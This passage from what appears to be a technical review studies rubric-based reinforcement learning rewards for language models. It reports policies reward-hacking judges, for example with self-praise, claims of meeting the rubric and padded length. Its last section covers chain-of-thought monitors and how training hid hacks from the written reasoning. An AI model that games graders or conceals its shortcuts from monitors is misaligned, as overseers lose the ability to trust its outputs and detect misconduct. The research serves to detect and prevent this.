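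| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Outcome only | Equal mix | Ranking | Separate normalization |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 2 | +1.73 | +1.05 | +0.50 | +0.73 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.42 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

On hard problems, all of these rewards still reinforce correct answers reached by unsound reasoning, because any correct answer scores well above the group average. On easy problems, all of them except the outcome reward discourage such answers. Rubrics can therefore help most in groups where the outcome reward no longer gives a training signal. Such groups are common. In *PAPO*, the share of rollouts with an advantage of zero rose from about 40% to 69% as Qwen2.5-7B trained with an outcome reward.

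When all eight rollouts are correct, the weight makes no difference. An equal mix gives rewards of 1 and 0.625, and a mix with 99% outcome weight gives 1 and 0.9925. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into +1 and −1. So even if a developer chooses a small rubric weight as a precaution, the rubric alone determines the normalized rewards on the easiest problems.

That control extends to the judge's mistakes. Suppose all eight rollouts are sound, but the judge wrongly fails one of them on one of four criteria. That rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, a stronger penalty than a wrong answer receives in a group where half the answers are wrong. If the judge makes this mistake on 2% of criteria, nearly half of such groups will contain at least one mistake.

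One remedy is to skip the division by the standard deviation, as Bi, Liu and colleagues do in a method described below. The mixing weight then again affects the size of the advantages. When all eight answers are correct and half the rollouts are sound, an equal mix gives advantages of ±0.19, while a mix with 90% outcome weight gives about ±0.04.

When every rollout in a group is wrong, a reward that ranks only correct rollouts provides no training signal, while a mixed reward still can. For example, if four wrong rollouts have a rubric score of 0.5 and the other four have 0.25, the four with the higher score get an advantage of +1. This can help a model make partial progress on a problem it cannot yet solve, but it also means that training reinforces wrong answers based only on the judge's scores.

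### Using the rubric alone, or normalizing it separately

Without the outcome reward, a rollout with a wrong answer gets the same advantage as one that reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning, if their rubric scores are equal. That may be reasonable if the rubric captures everything that matters, but it leaves no independent check on the judge. Mang and colleagues trained this way for 200 steps without a collapse in accuracy. Their run may have been too short to show one. The rubric-only run in *PAPO* reached 44.0% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, within 300 steps, and its accuracy fell to 2.4% only after step 600. Mang and colleagues' problem-specific rubrics may also be harder to exploit than the single three-level scale that *PAPO* used for every problem.

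Multiplying the two scores keeps the reward for wrong answers at zero, and in the example it gives correct answers with unsound reasoning a slightly negative advantage. But a single harsh rubric score of 0 gives a correct answer the same reward as a wrong one.

The method proposed in *PAPO* calculates two advantages and adds them. The outcome advantage compares all eight rollouts, while the rubric advantage compares only the correct ones:

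$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i^{\text{outcome}}-\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{r_i^{\text{rubric}}-\mu_C}{\sigma_C}$$

The subscript C means that the mean and standard deviation are taken over the correct rollouts only, and the rubric term is zero for wrong rollouts. In the example, every correct rollout has an outcome term of +1. The rubric term is +1 for the sound ones and −1 for the unsound ones, so the two terms sum to zero for the unsound ones.

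On OlympiadBench, the best accuracy was 46.3% with the outcome reward, 46.7% with the product and 51.3% with separate normalization. The researchers attribute much of the improvement to groups in which every answer is correct. But in those groups the outcome is always 1, so the product equals the rubric score, and normalizing it gives exactly the same advantages as separate normalization. The improvement over the product must therefore come from groups with both correct and wrong answers, where separate normalization often gives the rubric more weight. If the correct answers with unsound reasoning scored 0.5 on the rubric instead of 0.25, their advantage would be 1.2 lower than that of the sound ones under the product, but still 2 lower under separate normalization.

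*GDPO* (2026), a method for training with several rewards, also normalizes each reward before adding them, but over the whole group. This is meant to keep different combinations of rewards distinct. In an equal mix, a correct rollout with a rubric score of 0 and a wrong rollout with a rubric score of 1 both receive 0.5. Normalizing the rewards separately usually gives the two rollouts different totals. In the example, the totals would be +2.73, +0.42 and −1.58 before a final rescaling. Because wrong rollouts are included in the rubric comparison, they can still gain from a high rubric score, which the method in *PAPO* rules out.

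### Giving some criteria priority

These designs reduce a rubric to one number before combining it with the outcome. Other designs treat some criteria differently from the rest.

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RGR-GRPO, a method that divides each rubric into factual criteria, which cover intermediate and final results, and process criteria, which cover the essential steps and the logic. A rollout that meets every factual criterion gets the full reward of 1, even if it fails process criteria. Otherwise, its reward is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. This is meant to avoid penalizing a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference.

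This means RGR-GRPO does little to correct unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer. Suppose the factual criteria for the door problem are that each rhombus adds 0.4 to the width and that n is 20. A solution that assumes the 0.4 without using the angle meets both criteria and earns a reward of 1. A process criterion requiring the angle would apply only to solutions that already had a wrong result.

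The ablation results are consistent with this. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy across mathematics, science and general knowledge was 52.3% with an outcome reward, 53.5% with factual criteria alone and 53.7% with both factual and process criteria. The researchers did not measure whether the reasoning was sound. Process criteria helped slightly more when they were also used to revise rollouts. When none of the first seven rollouts met the whole rubric, the policy rewrote the best one with its failed criteria in the prompt, and the new version was added to the group. With this step, adding process criteria raised the average from 55.2% to 55.8%.

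*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RLR³, a method for problems with images that has a program check criteria wherever it can. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model extracts that value from the response and a program compares it with the target. The extracting model is not shown the target, so it cannot copy it. A judge scores the other criteria 0, 0.5 or 1. In the data for training the grader, a program could check about 61% of the criteria.

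RLR³ also marks some criteria as essential. Failing one of them, or meeting two or more only partly, reduces the whole reward to zero, so extra merits cannot make up for a basic failure. Before applying this rule, the method spreads out scores that lie close together. If every response scores well on a criterion, for example 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99, the scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This makes small differences visible, but it can also make high scores count as only partly meeting essential criteria. As published, the formulas give zero to a response that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria if other responses in the group score 0.99 on both and none scores below 0.9.

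The researchers tested their grader, which uses a program for some checks, on responses written to fool it. For responses without a final answer, it wrongly gave credit on 11.5% of criteria, compared with 15.1% when a language model did all the checking. For deliberately adversarial responses, the figures were 18.0% and 21.2%. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% either way, so testing only those would have missed the benefit of using a program. However, a program can't check how the model obtained a value, so it will accept a correct number that the reasoning doesn't support.

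### Rewarding individual steps

All the designs so far give every token of a rollout the same advantage, including the tokens of a faulty step in an otherwise good solution. This often misdirects the training signal. When Xie and colleagues checked Qwen3-8B's solutions step by step, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with a correct answer were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with a wrong answer (1,622 of 3,252) were right.

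The 49.9% is probably an overestimate of how much good work a reward for the whole response would penalize. The judge was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so it counted a step as right if the step followed correctly from an earlier mistake.

Their method, SRaR (Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards), gives each step its own advantage. It uses their GPT-5-written rubrics and works as follows:

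1. The policy writes its solution under numbered headings, "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on.
2. For each criterion, the judge decides whether the solution meets it and names the step it concerns.
3. Each verdict becomes a number. Suggested steps share a total of +0.8, bonuses share +1.0 and pitfalls share −1.0. With four suggested steps in the rubric, for example, each one met earns 0.2.
4. The method adds up the numbers for each step, giving a step score d.
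5. It compares step 1 with step 1 in the other rollouts, step 2 with step 2, and so on, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.
6. It adds the result to the outcome advantage for every token in that step.

For a token in step k of rollout i, the advantage is therefore

$$\hat{A}_{i,k} = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{d_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where r is 90% accuracy and 10% correct formatting. If only one rollout has a criterion attached to step k, the second term is zero.

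The problem with x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4 shows the effect. Suppose that every rollout multiplies the equations in step 1, expands the product in step 2 and concludes in step 3. Four rollouts do everything correctly. Two forget the 2 in the expansion but write the correct answer, 10, anyway. Two forget it and answer 12. If the judge places each criterion on the step where it belongs, and we leave out the bonus, the advantages are:

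| Rollouts | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 4 sound, answer 10 | +0.58 | +1.58 | +1.58 |
| 2 forget the 2, answer 10 | +0.58 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| 2 forget the 2, answer 12 | −1.73 | −2.73 | −2.73 |

Training now discourages both the faulty expansion and the miracle step after it, and still reinforces the valid first step of the same solutions. But it heavily penalizes that first step in the two rollouts whose final answer is 12. This happens because the equations are multiplied correctly in every rollout, so the rubric term for step 1 is zero and only the outcome advantage remains. SRaR therefore only partly solves the problem that the 49.9% figure was meant to illustrate.

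Missing steps are another weak point. The judge is instructed to return −1 as the step number when no step is relevant to a criterion, and the published formulas then have no tokens to penalize for the failure. A solution to the door problem that never mentions the angle might therefore lose no reward, whereas a score for the whole response would fall.

Comparing steps by number also assumes that rollouts divide their work in the same way. If one solution restates the problem in step 1, its step 2 corresponds to step 1 in the others, and the comparison may penalize its step 1 for lacking work that appears in step 2.

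### What the SRaR ablations show

Xie and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|--|--|
| Full method | 72.53% |
| Without a separate outcome advantage | 72.06% |
| Without normalization of step scores | 56.76% |
| Before training | 53.02% |

Without normalization, the policy learned to put its whole solution under "Step 1" because this raised the bonus for each token. A solution that meets four suggested steps worth 0.2 each gets a bonus of 0.2 per token if it spreads them over four headings, but 0.8 per token if it puts them all under one.

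Normalization prevented the collapse in the experiment, but it does not fully remove the incentive to put all the credit in one step. If seven rollouts spread their credit over four steps and an eighth puts it all in step 1, the eighth has a step score of 0.8 and the others have 0.2. The rubric term then adds 2.65 to the advantage of the eighth rollout's entire solution. The incentive disappears only when all the rollouts in a group do the same. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could combine several operations into one step, but expect this to make the reward coarser, not larger. Tracking the number of steps per solution during training would help detect this behavior.

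Computing the outcome advantage separately made little difference. Merging the two rewards lowered the average by 0.47 points but raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 61.15% to 62.60%. The paper argues that keeping the rewards separate stops a rollout from inflating its overall advantage by gaming the rubric. By the formula, this is true only of the outcome term, because extra rubric credit still raises the advantage of the step that earns it.

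The judge also needs to identify reliably which step each criterion applies to. On 664 criteria from training rollouts, the judge agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time about whether the solution met a criterion. When both named a specific step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. If these two kinds of disagreement are independent, the judge and the annotators agree on both the verdict and the step for only about 72% of criteria. Repeated judgments of the same solution agreed more than 98% of the time, so most of these disagreements were not random, and a policy can learn to exploit consistent mistakes more easily than random ones.

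### Did the steps become sounder?

To test the reasoning itself, Xie and colleagues took one response to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and had a judge check every step. They compared SRaR with training that used the same rubrics to score whole responses:

| Model | Correct answer, all steps correct | Correct answer, at least one wrong step | Wrong answer |
|--|--|--|--|
| Before training | 4 | 0 | 26 |
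| Rubric score for the whole response | 10 | 2 | 17 |
| SRaR | 14 | 0 | 16 |

The middle row adds up to 29 because one response contained no reasoning that the researchers could divide into steps.

The paper emphasizes that every correct answer from SRaR had entirely correct steps. The same was true of the untrained model, but it had only four correct answers. SRaR's 14 fault-free solutions are also weak evidence, since they are compatible with a true rate of faulty solutions as high as 19%. The two trained models gave 26 correct answers, and the only two with faulty steps came from the whole-response model. If those two had fallen at random among the 26, both would have come from that model about 20% of the time.

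The share of all responses with both a correct answer and correct steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, but half of that increase comes from SRaR having two more correct answers. An increase this size could also be due to chance. A more convincing test would compare several hundred correct answers from each model, with people checking a sample of the judge's verdicts.

### The cost of judging

Jia and colleagues report a 40% overhead for AutoRubric, even with only one judge call per rollout. At that rate, a run that would take ten hours with an outcome reward would take about fourteen. Running several copies of the judge in parallel would save time but need more GPUs.

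The choice of reward also affects how much judging is needed. Mixed rewards and SRaR require a judgment for every rollout. The method in *PAPO* requires one only for each correct rollout, so four instead of eight in the example at the start of this section. Ranking requires a single, longer call for the whole group. The *PAPO* method and ranking can both skip any group with fewer than two correct answers, so they save the most judge calls on hard problems.

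A smaller judge is another option. When Xie and colleagues replaced their 20-billion-parameter judge with Qwen3-4B, average accuracy after SRaR training fell by only 1.5 points, to 71.0%. They did not repeat the step-by-step check with this judge, so the smaller judge may have led to worse reasoning.

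## How models learn to satisfy a rubric without reasoning better

There are two ways a policy can raise its rubric score without reasoning better. The judge may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. For example, the first criterion for the door problem requires a solution to use the 60° angle to show that each rhombus adds 0.4 to the width. A careless judge might credit a solution that mentions both numbers but never connects them. Even a judge that applied every criterion correctly would give full marks to a solution that meets all three criteria and then makes false claims about rhombuses, because no criterion forbids them.

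Grading the same responses in three ways throughout training helps to tell the two causes apart:

| Training judge | Stronger judge, same rubric | Strong judge, no rubric | Likely explanation |
|--|--|--|--|
| Rises | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | The judge credits criteria that the responses do not meet |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The rubric leaves something out |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The responses are improving |

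Most of the evidence comes from open-ended questions in medicine and science, where no program can check the answer. Evidence from mathematics is thinner.

### When the judge credits unmet criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons on open-ended questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubric scores alone, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics but was not used in training. On the model's responses before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both subjects.

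With GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

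The rising share is not conclusive by itself, because random grading mistakes make up more of the new credits once the policy meets the easier criteria and few real gains remain. HealthBench scores are firmer evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of the gain (the paper reports a quarter). With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the score reached 31.9% and stayed near there.

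The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only one of them. In 35%, it credited something the response implied but did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mere mention of the topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should prevent some mistakes of the first kind. But the connection between two steps of reasoning is often what matters, so it needs its own criterion.

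A panel of leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising long after that point. The signal could therefore show when to stop training, but it cannot detect what the rubric omits. It may also work less well in mathematics, where a rubric that states intermediate results reveals much of the solution.

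### Claiming to meet the rubric

A response can also mislead the judge with claims about its own quality. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of preparing a model for rubric-based training on open-ended science questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated answers written by a stronger model that could see the rubric. In on-policy distillation (OPD), it wrote its own answers and learned to match the stronger model's probabilities for each next token.

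After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of the fine-tuned model's responses for mentioning the rubric or making claims about their own correctness, length or structure, compared with 1.7% of the distilled model's. One flagged response, which was supposed to derive a Boltzmann distribution, stated that "the answer is at least 7000 words long" and that it "meets the rubric criteria". The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks. The distilled model's response to the same problem included explicit formulas and scored 0.648.

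The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, instructing it not to give credit for such claims alone. The fine-tuned model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the distilled model's barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. Qwen3-32B could evidently recognize many of the empty claims when instructed not to credit them.

The fine-tuned model may have learned the habit from its examples, because the stronger model that wrote them had instructions to maximize the rubric score. But in a separate run without that instruction, the policy still learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content.

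Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built known biases into the reward to study how reward hacking develops. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and medical conversations, and added 0.5 to the rubric score whenever a response had a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a particular format, blessings and self-praise.

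In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when good responses already had the rewarded feature more often than bad ones. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was large and deliberate, so these runs do not show how often ordinary judges cause such damage.

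### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for omissions by comparing the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b against the original model on 500 questions. The three panel models judged each pair of responses both with and without the rubric. According to the paper's text, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The paper's results table, which covers the 432 prompts without ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the conclusion is the same with either pair of figures.

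Without the rubric, the judges also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|--|--|--|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for grading without a rubric probably increased the contrast, because they told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. The effect was weaker on HealthBench questions, where judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of untied prompts. Still, the drop in factual correctness is hard to explain as a matter of taste.

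The criteria suggest an explanation. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while under 9% depended on avoiding errors or other unwanted content. Adding a paragraph can satisfy more of the criteria that reward inclusion, and it rarely makes a response fail a criterion it already meets.

Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria. Eighteen require particular content, one forbids false statements, and one requires the response to stay on topic. A short, accurate answer that includes six of the required items scores 8/20, or 40%. A rambling answer that includes twelve but strays off topic and contains a false statement scores 12/20, or 60%. Further false statements don't lower the score, because the response has already failed that criterion.

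The trained model's behavior fits this account. Its responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The share of presence criteria it met, by weight, rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the other kind it met fell from 52% to 50%. Among responses to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of them. This suggests the model made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not train on a rubric with a different balance of the two kinds.

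Rubrics for mathematics can have the same imbalance. AutoRubric's criteria all describe steps that a solution should contain, and its rubric-trained model also wrote longer responses. Some of the extra length may be useful intermediate steps, so length alone is not evidence that the model gamed the rubric.

### Repetitive self-correction in mathematics

Xie and colleagues report a possible case of gaming on problems with checkable answers. They argue that rubrics applied to the whole response reward visible effort, which teaches a model to correct and recheck itself endlessly. They tested this on 960 responses to AIME 2025 problems for each model:

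| Model | Self-correction phrases per response | Looping responses | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy otherwise |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Before training | 0.9 | 56.8% | 25.9% | 16.1% |
| Rubric score for the whole response | 25.4 | 48.1% | 24.2% | 53.4% |
| SRaR | 14.8 | 26.5% | 42.5% | 52.8% |

Self-correction phrases increased sharply, but the looping rate fell, which weakens the claim that rubrics cause looping. The study counted a response as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, went back to "Step 1", repeated a step heading, or had more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. The untrained model averaged 0.9 self-correction phrases per response, so at most about 4% of its responses could have had more than 20. Nearly all of its looping was therefore repeated text or headings. Training seems to have reduced that kind of looping and increased self-correction.

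The increase in self-correction may not come from the rubrics. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on outcomes, and the paper describes looping as a common failure of RLVR-trained models. The rubrics mostly reward specific mathematical steps, though a bonus can reward cross-checking. Looping can also lower the reward. In one geometry problem, the model trained with whole-response scores wrote almost 31,000 characters, including 34 revision phrases, and ran out of space before giving an answer. Counting the same phrases in an outcome-only run would show how much the rubrics contributed.

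Gaming is clearer in the mathematics experiments described earlier. Accuracy collapsed when *PAPO* rewarded only the rubric score, and a policy trained with unnormalized step rewards put its whole solution under "Step 1".

### Dropping random criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random subset of criteria from the reward at each training step. All the rollouts for a problem are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion, such as starting every answer with a bulleted summary to seem well organized, therefore doesn't earn credit at every step.

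They trained Qwen3 models on open-ended medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored responses to new questions throughout training. These are its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
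| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the best score. In science, the score fell 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped and 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping at the best checkpoint would have prevented more of the decline than dropout did, but a developer needs a stronger judge or another independent signal to find that checkpoint. Dropping 60% of the criteria, which the researchers tried only in medicine, led to a slightly lower score late in training than dropping none.

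Dropout does not remove the incentive to take shortcuts. Suppose one response leads its group by four points on a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average two points. But the standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first response and 1 for the second, so the reward for excelling on one criterion is less reliable. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

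A variant called block dropout groups criteria that resemble each other and drops the whole group at once. Otherwise, a shortcut could still earn credit from a remaining criterion that asks for almost the same thing. The paper reports that block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but nearly all of its results come from single runs. The exception is ordinary dropout with the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, where two runs ended at 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The paper uses the 26.2% run to show that dropout helps and the 23.1% run to show that block dropout helps more. The evidence for ordinary dropout is more convincing in science, where it improved the late score at all three model sizes and both dropout rates.

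Dropout may help little with short mathematical rubrics. The training rubrics averaged 27 to 30 criteria, and dropout always keeps at least three. An AutoRubric rubric has only three or four, so dropout could rarely remove more than one. It also cannot add a missing criterion or correct a judge's mistake.

### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for looking for omissions in a rubric before training starts. One language model writes a response intended to earn full marks despite a serious defect. If the grader gives it full marks and another model confirms the defect, a third model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the defective response now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

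In one example, the original rubric requires only that a response name Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also requires the correct location.

Across nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing a defective response. The repaired rubrics were also the most accurate on both mathematics sets, but two competing methods did slightly better on a set of reasoning problems.

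The researchers then trained three models on open-ended chat prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, often by a small margin. It kept its lead on the measures that correct for length and formatting, and the researchers call this indirect evidence of less gaming. They do not report whether the training judge's scores diverged from a stronger judge's during training.

RubricArmor also depends on models to detect defects, so a defect they all miss will stay in the rubric. The attacking model has to predict what the policy will do, and the policy may find a different weakness later. For mathematics, a developer could supplement these invented attacks with correct answers that the policy itself reached by unsound reasoning.

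### Penalties and the outcome reward

Criteria that penalize specific faults could balance those that reward content. A developer could add them during training as new faults appear in the rollouts. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed such penalties but did not test them.

Xie and colleagues tested penalties in mathematics, though they measured accuracy, not gaming. SRaR's average accuracy was 72.0% with only pitfalls, 71.4% with only suggested steps, and 72.5% with every type of criterion, so penalties can guide training about as well as positive criteria. But in a sample of 100 rollouts, solutions with correct answers triggered only 2.5% of the pitfalls, while those with wrong answers triggered 24.2%. These pitfalls mostly separated right answers from wrong ones, which the outcome reward already does. To catch false positives, a penalty has to target a fault that can still lead to the right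 answer, such as dividing by the side of the rhombus without using the angle, and no list can cover every such fault.

When a program can check the answer, keeping the outcome reward limits how much a model can game the rubric. Multiplying the outcome and rubric scores prevented the collapse in *PAPO*, and computing separate advantages for each can provide similar protection.

This protection does not cover the reasoning behind correct answers. When every rollout for the door problem ends in 20, a policy can still increase its reward by adding a sentence about the 60° angle that the judge mistakes for a derivation, or by leaving a shortcut out of its written reasoning. Neither change would show up in accuracy on the training problems.

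## When grading the reasoning makes it less honest

A policy that leaves a shortcut out of its written reasoning may earn a better rubric score, but it becomes harder to supervise. Developers read chains of thought to check whether a model is cheating or pursuing aims they did not intend. Usually a second language model, called a monitor, does most of the reading. A chain of thought is monitorable if the monitor can detect misconduct from it. The objection to grading reasoning is that it can change what a model writes without changing what it does, so people lose a way to see its intentions.

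*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reported that reading the chain of thought could catch reward hacking in programming tasks far better than inspecting actions and outputs alone. It also found that training against a monitor could hide the bad behavior from the monitor without removing it. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from several companies and institutes urged developers to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring and warned that it was fragile.

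### The Gemini training run

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached a model's written reasoning. It happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

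| Measure | Change over the run |
|--|--|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features in the second row track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. A developer who counted only hacking-related terms would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. But at the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks in its reasoning, so a monitor would have missed many of them but not most.

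In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although the comparison covers only two runs. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their chains of thought, which could make them quicker to learn this kind of omission. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

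### How much grading does harm?

OpenAI and Anthropic have also graded reasoning by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) discloses that this happened while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but kept its policy against grading reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three Anthropic models and went unnoticed for a long time.

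OpenAI's two main pieces of evidence were that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' results on a monitorability test stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* calls this moderately strong evidence against serious damage, but explains how both checks could miss a rare effect. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowered the scores of only those rollouts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in its test results.

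The review tentatively estimates a 3% chance of such suppression. Even if it occurred, according to the review, the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage, and the main loss would be earlier evidence of the model's bad intentions.

Rubric training puts far more pressure on the reasoning than OpenAI's affected grader did. That grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and its scores hardly depended on the reasoning. In AutoRubric, a judge grades the reasoning on two thirds of the training problems, and its score goes directly into the reward. OpenAI's results therefore do not show that rubrics are harmless to monitoring. However, a mathematics rubric mostly encourages very different behavior from the penalty in Google's run.

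### Penalizing an admission or rewarding a derivation

Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer 80% of the time and a genuine derivation does so 60% of the time. A right answer earns a reward of 1. The table compares a penalty of 0.5 for mentioning the shortcut with a bonus of 0.5 for a complete derivation that ends in the right answer. The last row assumes that the judge accepts the fitted derivation whenever the answer is right.

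| What the model does | Outcome only | With the penalty | With the bonus |
|--|--|--|--|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Derives the answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it, then fits a derivation to the answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

With the penalty, the model earns the most reward by still using the shortcut but no longer mentioning it. The bonus gives the model no reason to hide the shortcut, and it rewards a genuine derivation more than the shortcut alone. But the model earns even more by fitting a derivation to an answer it already has.

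In mathematics, a derivation written to fit an answer the model already had may be acceptable. If the derivation is valid, a reader can use it to check the answer, regardless of how the model found it. But a monitor has to work out why a model acted as it did, and a justification written afterwards can be valid without revealing the reason. The text may therefore become less useful as a record of the model's motives even as it becomes more useful as a proof.

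Many rubrics also contain penalties, and even a penalty for a mathematical error can reward leaving a step out. In the SRaR rubric for the problem with x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, expanding the product correctly earns about 0.27 before normalization, and expanding it wrongly loses 1. Omitting the expansion may lose nothing, like other missing steps in SRaR. If so, and if the policy can find the answer without writing the expansion, omitting it scores higher on average unless the policy gets it right more than 79% of the time.

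*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewards disclosure, the reverse of Google's accidental penalty. The researchers insert material into the prompt that may influence the answer. One call to a fixed language model checks whether the final answer shows that influence, without access to the reasoning. A second call reads only the reasoning and checks whether it openly cites the inserted material as a reason for the decision. The policy's reward depends on both results.

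Both calls receive the inserted material, so the grader can identify what the model should disclose. A judge grading an ordinary mathematics problem cannot tell where the answer came from. Simply rewarding admissions of guessing would not solve this, because the policy could learn to write them even when they were false.

### Private reasoning and the solution shown to the user

Many reasoning models write a private chain of thought and then a solution for the user. In the door problem, a model might write privately that 8.0 ÷ 0.4 is 20 and that 20 looks plausible, then give a solution that derives the width of a rhombus from the 60° angle. If a judge reads both texts and penalizes guessing, the policy can earn a higher reward by leaving out the private remark. If the judge reads only the solution, the remark doesn't lower the reward, and a monitor can still find it.

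The rubric methods described earlier grade different texts:

| Method | Text that the judge grades |
|--|--|
| RLCER | The chain of thought, separately from the final answer |
| SRaR | The numbered steps of a model running without separate thinking |
| AutoRubric | The whole trajectory, with reasoning and answer together |

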